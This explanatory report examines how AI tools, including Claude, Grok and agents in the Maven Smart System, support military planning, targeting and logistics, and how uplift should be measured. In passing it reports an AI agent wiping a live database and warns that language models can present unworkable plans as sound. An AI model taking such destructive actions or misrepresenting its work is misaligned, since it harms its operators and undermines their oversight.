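# Frontier AI in military operational planning: uses, evidence of uplift and international law

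## What does a military planning staff do, and what counts as uplift?

Operational planning is the staff work that turns orders from above into a plan that forces can carry out. Officers who specialise in intelligence, operations, supply, communications or law do this work, and a commander makes the decisions. Many armed forces now give these staffs AI tools to sort intelligence, propose targets, draft plans and arrange supplies. Some of these tools are large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to read and write language. The most capable current LLMs are called frontier models. Other tools use narrower kinds of AI, such as image recognition, and a military software platform may combine several kinds in one interface.

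These tools are decision-support systems, software that gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. The distinction depends on what a system is used to do, since the same image-recognition program could mark a suspected vehicle on an analyst's screen or steer a munition into a vehicle that no person chose. The distinction can also be less clear in practice. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds still formally makes the decision, but may be showing automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

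Two bodies of international law apply to the force that such staffs plan. *Jus ad bellum* governs when a state may use force, and international humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may use it.

### From an order to a plan

US joint doctrine, the common guidance for operations that involve more than one military service, divides planning into seven steps. First, an order or a looming crisis starts the process. The staff then analyses the mission, develops courses of action (proposed ways to accomplish the mission), tests them, compares them, asks the commander to approve one and writes the orders. The commander may choose, change or reject any proposed course of action.

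In a hypothetical case, a flood has destroyed the only bridge to a town of 20,000 people, and a headquarters receives an order to get supplies there within three days and keep them coming for a month.

In mission analysis, the staff states the problem, its tasks, limits, assumptions and risks before proposing any solution. Here the planners work out that each resident needs about 2 kilograms of food, water and medicine a day, or 40 tonnes in total. They identify tasks the order doesn't mention, such as clearing a landing site and agreeing with the mayor on who hands out the goods. They also write down their assumptions, such as that the river will fall by the weekend, so that someone can check them.

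They then develop three courses of action. Five helicopters, each carrying 4 tonnes twice a day, could deliver exactly 40 tonnes a day. Trucks could bring in 100 tonnes a day over a temporary bridge, but engineers would need four days to lay it, which misses the three-day deadline. The third course uses helicopters until the bridge opens and trucks after that.

The staff usually tests the proposals in a wargame, playing each one through against what could go wrong. Suppose fog cancels every helicopter's morning trip. The airlift's deliveries halve to 20 tonnes, and it has no spare capacity to catch up. The mixed plan falls at most 80 tonnes behind in the first four days, and the trucks' extra 60 tonnes a day make up the shortfall by the sixth day. The staff compares the proposals on speed, reliability and risk to crews, and the commander approves the mixed plan but changes it so that medicine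 goes on the first flights. The aviation, engineer and transport units then receive orders setting out what to do and when.

Commanders may depart from this sequence. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, joint doctrine has been official advice since January 2019, with the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations".

The Army's version, the military decision-making process, is very similar. It also has seven steps, which The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-making Process (MDMP)* sets out, and staffs use it for both crisis response and large-scale combat. Kuczynski (2023) writes in *Military Decision-Making Process* that staffs need time and training to become expert in it.

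The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) describes how the planning process works under pressure in large-scale combat operations (LSCO). It draws on what Army trainers saw in division exercises. A division works on three planning horizons at once. One cell controls the current fight, a future-operations cell with five authorised posts refines the next one, and a plans cell with nine works on what comes after that. In the flood case, the first cell would manage today's flights while the second finished the bridge plan and the third prepared the handover to civilian engineers. A fully manned plans cell needs about two days for the whole process, and the paper describes a full run every day as unrealistic, especially with several courses of action.

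When a planning staff has to cut something, it tends to cut testing. The U.S. Army trainers often saw staffs go from developing a course of action straight to choosing targets for it. Others squeezed development and testing into one meeting, which fails because a staff needs a finished proposal to test. A relief staff that did the same would find out about the fog only when its pilots reported it. An AI tool that drafts proposals faster therefore helps a staff that is weak at testing only if the staff uses the saved hours to test. The paper also quotes a standard for the result, which is that a good plan "facilitates effective action in the face of unforeseen events", whether or not events follow the plan.

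### The targeting cycle

The flood mission has no adversary and needs no targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) points out that not every operation needs them. Where there is an adversary, targeting runs alongside planning. The publication defines targeting as selecting and prioritizing targets and matching the appropriate response to them. A target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against, by force or otherwise. In Panama in 1989, for example, a US task force struck a point 500 metres from a Panamanian base and used leaflets and loudspeakers to urge the garrison to surrender, according to the Joint Staff J7's *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018).

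The joint cycle has six phases, and staffs may work on several at once:

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and limits.
2. Analysts develop targets, studying how an adversary's system works and which parts of it matter to the objectives.
3. Planners match means to targets, estimating how likely each available means is to produce the effect the commander wants.
4. The commander approves a prioritized list, and the staff assigns forces to it.
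5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. The staff assesses the results, which feed into the next round.

Most of the checking happens in the second phase. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes vetting, in which the wider intelligence community verifies the analysis behind a target, from validation, a check of whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. Validation continues until forces act on the target or drop it. Candidate targets then go on a target list, a restricted list or a no-strike list.

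How thoroughly a staff can do this work depends on the time available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff knows about early enough to schedule. Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late for that, usually within the current 24-hour period, so the staff has less time for the same checks. Saving an hour therefore matters more in dynamic targeting, and so do errors, because the staff has less time to catch them.

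The Joint Staff J7 paper calls targeting an extension of planning and describes two problems that arise when targeting is separated from planning. Specialists without clear guidance from the commander develop the targets they think important, which takes a lot of work and achieves little. Some headquarters also fixate on individual targets and lose sight of the operation. U.S. Air Force doctrine similarly warns against "target servicing", in which a staff simply matches available weapons to available targets. Software that lengthens the target list would make it easier to fall into fixation or target servicing.

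### What uplift means

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a staff's speed, quality of work or results, compared with the same staff without it. Strictly, nobody can observe this. A staff that plans the flood relief once without AI and then again with it has already learned about the fog. Researchers instead compare the averages of similar groups:

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{with AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without AI}}$$

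Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average on whatever measure the researchers chose. The result can be zero. It can also go the wrong way, if people spend longer correcting a draft than they would have spent writing one. (Where the measure is hours or casualties, a minus sign is the good news.)

Other writers define "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 guidelines for experiments of this kind, collects their conflicting definitions. The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute has used the term for the help that AI might give to people who mean harm. OpenAI, which rarely uses the word, has meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The framework prefers "treatment effect" for a difference that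 can go either way, because "uplift" suggests improvement. The neutral sense suits military planning better because part of the question is whether AI improves a staff's work at all.

### Output, quality and outcome

Claims about military AI often run together three things. Output is how fast a staff works and how many products it turns out. Quality is how many of those products would work. Outcome is what happens in the world, such as whether the mission succeeds, what losses the force takes and how many civilians come to harm. Suppose two equally good staffs plan the flood relief, one of them with an LLM, and get these invented results:

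| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output: hours to finish | 8 | 2 | 6 hours saved |
| Output: courses of action drafted | 3 | 6 | 3 more |
| Quality: courses of action that would work | 2 | 2 | none |
| Outcome: first day with a reliable 40 tonnes | day 5 | day 5 | none |

AI made this staff four times as fast and doubled its options. But the commander now has four bad proposals to reject instead of one, and the town gets its supplies on the same day as before, because the delivery date depends on when the engineers finish work on the bridge. If the six hours saved let the engineers set off before dark and finish a day early, the supplies would arrive sooner. Greater output can therefore improve the outcome, but someone has to show that it did in each case.

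In targeting, the corresponding measures would be the number of targets a staff nominates in a day, the share of those targets that analysts have identified correctly, and the effect on the campaign and on civilians. Total civilian harm can rise even when harm per strike falls. For example, if a force carries out twice as many strikes and harms a quarter fewer civilians per strike, total civilian harm rises by half.

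### What a sound study needs

Measuring any of this requires a comparison group that does the same task over the same period without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also asks that both groups use identical software, apart from the AI features. This condition is hard to meet for military systems because a new platform may introduce a shared map, a cleaned-up database and an LLM all at once. A staff using the new platform may outperform one on the old system because of the map, so the trial would measure the effect of the whole platform and provide little evidence about the LLM.

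Researchers should choose at random who gets the AI, because officers who volunteer for a new tool may be keener or better with computers, and would perhaps have done better anyway. The framework recommends measuring professional expertise and familiarity with AI beforehand and balancing the groups on both. Researchers then have to stop the control group from using AI, which is hard when anyone in it may have a chatbot on their phone.

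Graders should not know which plans were made with AI help. Under the guidelines, researchers remove identifying data, shuffle the plans, score both groups with the same scheme and check that graders agree with each other. LLMs make grading harder because they write fluently and at length, so a grader may reward a plan's polish even if the plan would fail. Speed is also a poor proxy for skill, because users can get faster without getting better at the task.

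Researchers should also publicly register the measure they will use before they collect data. Otherwise, a team that measures twenty outcomes and finds no effect on the one it cared about will be tempted to report another.

Numbers are the harder problem for armed forces. For new claims about what AI causes, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* wants a *p*-value below 0.005, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large in fewer than one trial in 200. Where earlier research gives no guide, it suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores ordinarily spread). The usual formula gives the group size needed to detect an effect of 0.4 four times out of five:

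$$n = \frac{2\,(2.81 + 0.84)^2}{0.4^2} \approx 167$$

That sample size is manageable when testing individual officers. Testing whole plans cells of nine would require about 1,500 people in each group, and far more cells than the Army has divisions. Detecting an effect of a full standard deviation would require only about 27 cells per group. Experiments on real staffs are therefore likely to detect large effects and miss modest ones, so a small trial that finds no effect is weak evidence that none exists.

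Even a well-run trial supports only a narrow claim. Under the framework's template, a claim specifies the people and task, the AI they could use, the size of the change and its margin of error, the comparison, and the length of the study. A result from captains who spent a day planning flood relief with one model does not generalize to a corps staff using a different model in wartime.

Much of the evidence on military AI comes from outside such trials. Benchmarks score a model's answers to a fixed set of problems with no staff involved, so they measure capability but not uplift. Wartime figures usually compare a force before and after it adopted a system, but over the same period the force may also have gained more aircraft, better intelligence or looser rules on what to strike. The comparison is more persuasive if a similar unit fighting over the same period without the system shows no such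 change.

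## How does AI help a staff find and choose targets?

Most public information about AI in targeting concerns one American platform, the Maven Smart System (MSS). Built by the data company Palantir, MSS is the US Department of Defense's main AI-supported software for intelligence, targeting and command. It combines a shared map, computer vision that recognises objects in images, a program that ranks options and, more recently, LLMs. News reports often call all of this "the AI", so a claim that AI chose a target may have little to do with LLMs.

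The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. It draws on official demonstrations, press reports, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and documents Palantir has not published. Much of the information therefore comes from people who built, bought or ran the system, so the account is decent evidence of what the software is for but weak evidence of how well it works.

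### From drone video to a program of record

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrower job of helping intelligence analysts review drone video. Analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching for small signs of a threat, according to a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to Congress by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The project's engineers thought computer vision could scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. Stanley writes that they were right, but that this wasn't enough because analysts still had to move their findings between PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. The engineers then worked alongside the users and built software around how those users made decisions.

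Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018. *AI at war* (Pigman 2026) reports that more than 3,000 of its employees had signed a letter against the work. Pigman dates Palantir's arrival to 2024, but CSIS reports that the company joined shortly after Google left. Other contributors include Amazon, Microsoft and the defence contractor L3Harris, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

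MSS has since spread beyond its first users. In August 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps signed a licence that covers every Marine. Stanley put the total at over 50,000 users in May 2026, fewer than the roughly 80,000 that CSIS estimated from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote that MSS would become a program of record, an acquisition program with a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. By September MSS also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

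### How information moves through MSS

Information about a possible target can come from drone video, radar, intercepted signals or written reports, and many of the systems that collect it use their own data formats. MSS combines the information on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before MSS, analysts sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, has said that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are one person's impression, but they suggest that a shared map might save a staff a lot of time even without AI.

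Computer vision then handles the volume of imagery by searching satellite images and live drone video for objects that might matter and drawing a yellow box around each one on the user's screen. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images, so Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up. The Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does.

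Analysts review the labels and confirm or correct them. CSIS calls this human validation, but in Air Force targeting doctrine, validation means checking whether a target still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box contains a truck has checked neither. Most of what remains to be established, such as who owns the truck, what it carries and who is near it, requires other evidence. CSIS's account of the Pentagon's public demonstrations goes from selecting a detected target to choosing a unit to strike it, without mentioning the legal check. Staffs may well do that check at another point, or the demonstrations may leave it out.

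Stanley said in March 2026 that moving from finding a target to acting on it used to take eight or nine systems, with people transferring detections between them by hand. MSS shows where friendly forces and civilians are, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks units that could carry out a strike. In the demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

For example, suppose the flood has trapped a family on a roof. One helicopter could arrive in 10 minutes with enough fuel to hover for 5, and another could arrive in 20 minutes and hover for an hour. A program that ranks by arrival time puts the first helicopter on top, but one that first drops any aircraft with less than 15 minutes of hovering time puts the second there. A computer can easily do this for hundreds of aircraft at once. But someone chose the rule before the emergency began, and a hurried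 user who takes the top option is relying on that choice.

A user with the authority to order the strike then does so in the same software and watches its effects through the surveillance feeds. This covers at least part of assessment, the last phase of the targeting cycle. A camera can show that a building has collapsed, but if the staff was wrong about what the building was for, the footage may not reveal that mistake any better after the strike than before it.

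The demonstrations mostly resemble dynamic targeting, but wartime use seems to extend beyond it. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on MSS to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 air and missile campaign against Iran. Setting priorities requires judgment about the campaign's aims, which an image label can't provide. How much of that judgment came from the software rather than the staff isn't public.

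### What language models add

None of the steps so far needs a language model. Maven used computer vision for years before it added LLMs, and the ranking is a separate function. Language models work with the text and lists stored in the rest of the platform.

| Task | What other software in MSS does | What a language model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the situation | Puts many data sources on one map | Answers questions in plain language and summarises documents |
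| Find objects | Labels them in images and video | Looks for patterns across thousands of labels |
| Decide what to do | Ranks the units available | Drafts courses of action |
| Share intelligence with allies | Tracks requests and sends out products | Helps find the rule that applies |

Plain-language questions are probably the most widely useful of these, because they let people use the platform without having been trained on it. An officer could ask what crossed a certain bridge overnight instead of learning how to build the search. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list a tool called Maven Threads for analysing files that users upload. Another, Maven Agent Studio, offers assistants that can draw on an organisation's own information and tools.

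Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency before leaving government in 2025, gave Manson the most specific account of the other uses. He said a language model can identify patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections, and can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

Such a pattern is only as reliable as the labels it is based on. If the vision model mistakes buses for troop carriers, a language model could report a troop movement every weekday at eight, with no sign of doubt. A summary saves time, but it can make such a mistake harder to find. An analyst who doubts a single yellow box can look at the picture, but one who reads a paragraph about a month of movements has to know which of several hundred pictures to open.

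The evidence that staffs draft courses of action in MSS is weaker. A 2023 Palantir demonstration illustrated functions the company planned to build. In it, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives several proposals and advances parts of a plan from the same screen. The demonstration fits Batir's description, but neither shows how often real staffs work this way or whether the drafts are good.

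Staffs also use AI to share intelligence. Before American officers pass a product to an ally, they have to establish that the rules on foreign disclosure allow it, and the process is notoriously slow. MSS has a portal that tracks the policies, handles requests and sends releasable products to partners, with a policy library that runs on an LLM. This task may suit a language model better than finding and choosing targets does, because the material is text and the answer is usually in a document that a person can check. A wrong answer could still expose a source or keep a warning from an ally who needed it.

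It is hard to say how much all this adds to the older parts of MSS. CSIS's account gives only one separate estimate, from an anonymous official in Manson's book. The rest of the account describes the platform as a whole.

### Which models, and did Grok help to strike Iran?

MSS uses language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a software layer that can work with models from different companies. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic to bring its model, Claude, to classified systems. On 23 February 2026, five days before the campaign against Iran began, Claude was still the only model on those systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

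By then Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out over limits on Claude's use, and President Trump had ordered agencies to phase it out within six months. Central Command still used Claude, and Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that it did so for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. "Identifying targets" could mean anything from summarising reports about a known site to proposing a new one, and the public record doesn't show which.

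In June 2026 news outlets reported that another model, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran. The reports were based on a sworn statement by Stanley, which the Justice Department filed with a legal brief on 15 June. The news agency AFP saw the brief, and Space War published its story as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. The government was defending the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress how much the armed forces need Grok.

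In the sworn statement, which The Debrief (2026) quotes, Stanley said that a government version of Grok runs in MSS and supports targeting among other missions. Stanley wrote that "MSS frontier workflows" had enabled forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and said this showed the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model". In its summary, The Debrief says the chatbot fired the missiles, which Stanley did not claim.

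Stanley also gave no dates, as Sheera points out in *US Military Used Musk's Grok AI to Fire 2,000 Missiles at Iran*. If the 96 hours were the first four days of the war, Grok seems unlikely to have played a large role. xAI had only just signed its agreement. On 17 March Stanley said that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). That month the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that OpenAI's model was already in place and that "the others" would follow, starting with Google's Gemini, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO 'pretty confident' about life after Anthropic*. This implies that Grok was not yet in place. On 25 May the military still relied heavily on Claude for MSS while 25 "power users" tested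 alternatives, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

The 96 hours could also have come later in the campaign. Two thousand targets in four days is 500 a day, and the campaign was still running at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to a CSIS count that Pigman cites. So Grok may have been added partway through, perhaps alongside Claude. Stanley's testimony to Congress in May doesn't settle this, because he credited MSS with the campaign's speed and named no language model. The best-supported reading is that Claude was the language model in use in the opening days, that Grok was in MSS by mid-June, and that Stanley credited Grok with what the whole platform achieved.

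It is unclear which models now run in MSS. On 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Different users may also have had different models at the same time. In March a Marine colonel said that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in MSS, according to Rozouvan and Barton in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Announcements about GenAI.mil add to the confusion. That site gives Pentagon staff access to chatbots for unclassified work (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). It is separate from MSS, so a model's arrival there is not evidence that the model helps with targeting.

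Officials and reporters disagree about how much a change of model matters. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says the technical swap takes minutes but expects retraining users to take much longer. Michael has called the disruption minimal because staff work in much the same way with each model, but he has also said that getting a new model onto classified systems takes a lot of work. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some of the prompts and workflows in MSS were written with Claude (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). A prompt that gets careful answers from one model may not get them from another. Staff who learned where Claude tends to make mistakes would have to learn this again for Grok, and a test of MSS with one model is limited evidence of how it would perform with another.

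### Agents that propose targets unprompted

In the workflows described so far, a person starts by looking at the map or asking a question. Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, starts by itself. It uses agents, which are language models set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools or documents. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are building the tool with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

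The Pentagon states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. By that description it is a decision-support system, but it still affects which options commanders consider. If agents read thousands of reports and present three options, they have filtered out nearly everything else. The commander can reject all three, but will find it hard to ask for an option the agents passed over or to notice that they missed an important report. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing and oversight, but its announcement included no test results.

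Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports several doubts, including one from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argued in July 2025 that some tasks are too complex for language models to do reliably. A model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the small unit of text it reads or writes. If a task needs more computation than the model's tokens allow, the model can't work out the answer and may give a wrong one.

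The argument is sound within its scope, but it probably isn't the main worry here. An agent can write out longer reasoning or pass a calculation to ordinary software, much as MSS already has a separate program to rank units. Many of the hard questions in targeting are also hard because information is missing. For example, more computation won't show who is inside a building if no sensor recorded it.

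Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company and edits a publication about agents, told Defense One of seeing agents compress weeks of analysts' work into an afternoon. Pashkov also described a company whose agent wiped a live database, and warned that agents can't detect their own mistakes unless someone sets them up carefully. In targeting, a plausible option based on an old report would be harder to notice than a wiped database because it would look like all the others, and a commander who receives it within seconds may feel pressure to respond just as quickly. Critics raised a similar concern about speed at a hearing in Washington in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

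The number of agents is also a problem. Stanley told Congress in May that the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 through GenAI.mil alone, for jobs such as searching the US legal code. A Pentagon intelligence security official outside the Agent Network program told Defense One that there is great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, but that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge.

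## How does AI help a staff write plans and organise supplies?

Public accounts of MSS give few details of how a language model drafts a course of action. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory have published far more about an experimental system called COA-GPT. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes how the system works and how it performed in a video game.

### From a prompt to a plan

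The 2024 version ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Goecks and Waytowich didn't retrain the model for military work. They put what it needed into the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Planning then went as follows:

1. The prompt told the model to act as a commander's assistant and included excerpts from Army doctrine on ways to attack and defend.
2. The staff added the mission, a description of the terrain and a list of the units on both sides with their positions. One version also took a map image.
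3. The model returned several proposals, each with a name, a short explanation and one command for every friendly unit.
4. An officer looked at the proposals as arrows on a map, picked one and asked for changes in ordinary English, and the model revised it.
5. Once the officer approved the plan, the program ran it in a simulator and reported the score and the losses on both sides.

The fixed format in the third step makes the plan testable. A chatbot asked to plan the flood relief might write a good paragraph about putting medical needs first, but a simulator couldn't run it. If the model has to give each helicopter a load, a destination and a departure time, ordinary software can work out what happens when fog cancels the morning flights.

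The model wrote its proposals in seconds, and an officer could have a final plan within a few minutes. Because staffs under pressure tend to skip testing, a quick simulation may help them more than a quick draft. In this version, though, the simulation came after approval, so an officer who disliked the result would have had to start another round.

### The 2024 test

Goecks and Waytowich tested the system in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, defeat 17 enemy units and take an objective. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, which mostly waited in fixed positions near the crossings. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, with 10 deducted for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge.

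The competitors were reinforcement learning programs, which learn by playing the game many times, and a human expert, who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. Some of the programs also had a training schedule built from one human demonstration.

With text alone and no human feedback, COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the reinforcement-learning programs. The version given a map image did about as well as those programs. Scores rose and varied less after human feedback, and the best version's average was 3.4 percent below the expert's. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than its competitors. The expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most enemy units.

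The researchers point out that the set-up may partly explain the losses. COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start and never adjusted it, while its competitors controlled their units throughout. Coming that close to the expert with a single set of orders is impressive. The scoring also understated losses, because a unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and was then lost still added 10 points, an exchange a commander might not accept. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), an Italian Army major's study that pays particular attention to COA-GPT, warns against relying too heavily on such metrics.

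The gain from feedback is harder to interpret. To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers gave every plan the same two comments. In the first, they told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and in the second, they told it how to divide most of the remaining force. This is a lot of tactical advice from people who knew the scenario. The gain shows that the model could follow good instructions, but an officer seeing the problem for the first time might not give any.

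Each version's average also came from a small sample. The 50 runs were five plans run ten times each, and in this game the same plan usually leads to much the same result. The test covered only one scenario, against an enemy that hardly reacted.

The researchers compared COA-GPT's speed with that of the best earlier program, which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. COA-GPT needed no training on the scenario, which saves time when the terrain or the forces change. But nobody timed a human staff writing the same plan, so the test measured the system's capability and not its uplift.

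The Army tried a later version at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. Researchers can now swap the underlying model, and leaders at several levels of command can draw their intent on a shared map, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Drawing should prevent some misunderstandings, for example about which of two bridges an officer means by "the northern one".

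The laboratory wants to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. That target can only apply to drafting, since people still have to agree on what the problem is and check the answer. The laboratory published its account on 24 July, while the exercise was still running, and gave no results. None appear to have been published since.

### A plan that reads well and overloads a truck

Supply plans must meet exact limits, such as how much each truck can carry and how late a delivery can arrive and still be useful. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, which doesn't guarantee that the last load will fit in the space left on the trucks.

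Suppose the bridge in the flood case has just opened and the staff has only two trucks, each able to carry 10 tonnes. They leave at 06:00, reach the town at 08:00, return by 10:00 and make a second trip that arrives at noon. The staff has to send seven loads that it can't split. The medicine (3 tonnes), water (7) and generator (6) must arrive by 08:00. The blankets (4), tents (8), fuel (2) and food (10) can wait until noon.

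A language model might propose the draft in this invented example:

| Trip | Model's draft | Tonnes | Solver's plan | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 1, 06:00 | Medicine, generator | 9 | Medicine, water | 10 |
| Truck 2, 06:00 | Water, fuel | 9 | Generator, blankets | 10 |
| Truck 1, 10:00 | Food | 10 | Food | 10 |
| Truck 2, 10:00 | Tents, blankets | 12 | Tents, fuel | 10 |

The draft reads well. It meets every deadline, sends the medicine with the generator that will power the clinic's refrigerator, and keeps the shelter's tents and blankets together. The total of 40 tonnes also matches what four trips can carry. But the last truck is 2 tonnes over its limit, and a busy officer who checks only the total will miss that.

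A solver is a conventional program that searches systematically for an answer that satisfies every limit. To use one, someone has to write the problem in a formal language. Let $x_{it}$ be 1 if load $i$ goes on trip $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the load's weight in tonnes. Then

$$\sum_t x_{it} = 1 \ \text{ for every load } i, \qquad \sum_i w_i\,x_{it} \le 10 \ \text{ for every trip } t$$

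The first condition puts each load on exactly one trip, and the second stops any truck from carrying too much. A further condition sets $x_{it}$ to 0 for the medicine, water and generator on the two later trips. The solver would reject the draft at once. It would also find that only one grouping of the loads works, because every truck must be exactly full.

Solvers can also prove that a task is impossible. Suppose the mayor asks for the fuel by 08:00 as well. The urgent loads would then weigh 18 tonnes, and the two early trips can carry 20. But the early trucks would have no room for the blankets, which would leave 22 tonnes for two later trips that can carry only 20. A solver would report that no plan exists. A language model might also identify the problem, or it might present an unworkable plan as sound.

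Few staff officers write formal problems, but a language model can help. In LLM+P, a design that Liu and colleagues described in 2023, the model translates a request in ordinary language into a formal problem, a conventional planning program solves it, and the model translates the answer back. An officer could then change a deadline by typing a sentence.

The weak point is the translation. If the model writes the limit as 12 tonnes instead of 10, the solver will return the best schedule for the wrong limit. The solver may also put fuel and food together unless someone has included a rule that they must travel separately. Officers should therefore check the list of limits at least as carefully as the schedule. The model's explanation can also be wrong. For example, it might write that the medicine and water travel together because both are urgent, when the real reason is that no other pairing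 fits.

### Can language models plan by themselves?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the best-known case that language models can't plan. His 2024 paper with colleagues, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reported that only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans for standard test problems would have worked. Performance fell further when researchers renamed the objects and actions without changing the problems' logic, which suggests the model was recalling familiar patterns more than working out a plan. Models were also poor at checking their own plans, so asking a model to review its plan did little to catch errors.

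Kambhampati proposed keeping the model and adding independent checkers. The model suggests a plan, each checker tests it against one kind of limit, and the errors go back to the model, which tries again. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4's success rate rose to 82 percent on problems about stacking blocks and 70 percent on problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. In the truck example, a checker would report that the last trip is 2 tonnes over the limit, and the model would then rearrange the loads.

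In this loop, unlike in LLM+P, the model still has to find the plan. The loop is therefore slower and less certain for a pure loading problem, but more flexible when part of the problem is hard to formalise. For example, an officer who knows that the mayor and the police chief don't get on can act as one of the checkers. COA-GPT already had an officer in that role, although its simulator didn't send errors back to the model.

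The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 percent of standard block-stacking problems and 52.8 percent of those with the terms renamed, but only about 24 percent of a set with more blocks. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as a strong conventional planner. Renaming still lowered its performance, but by less than it had for earlier models. Current models can also write and run code for a solver if they have the tools.

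The case for a separate checker is still strong. A staff that writes one supply plan a day with a model that is right 99 percent of the time would get three or four bad plans a year, and a computer can check the weights in each plan in a fraction of a second.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the Pentagon's best-known attempt to bring these methods to large headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced the project in March 2025 and chose Scale AI to lead it. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command were due to receive it first. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) reports that staff officers there can spend hundreds of hours gathering data from incompatible systems before they start to analyse it. The tools were meant to automate some of that work, help draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action.

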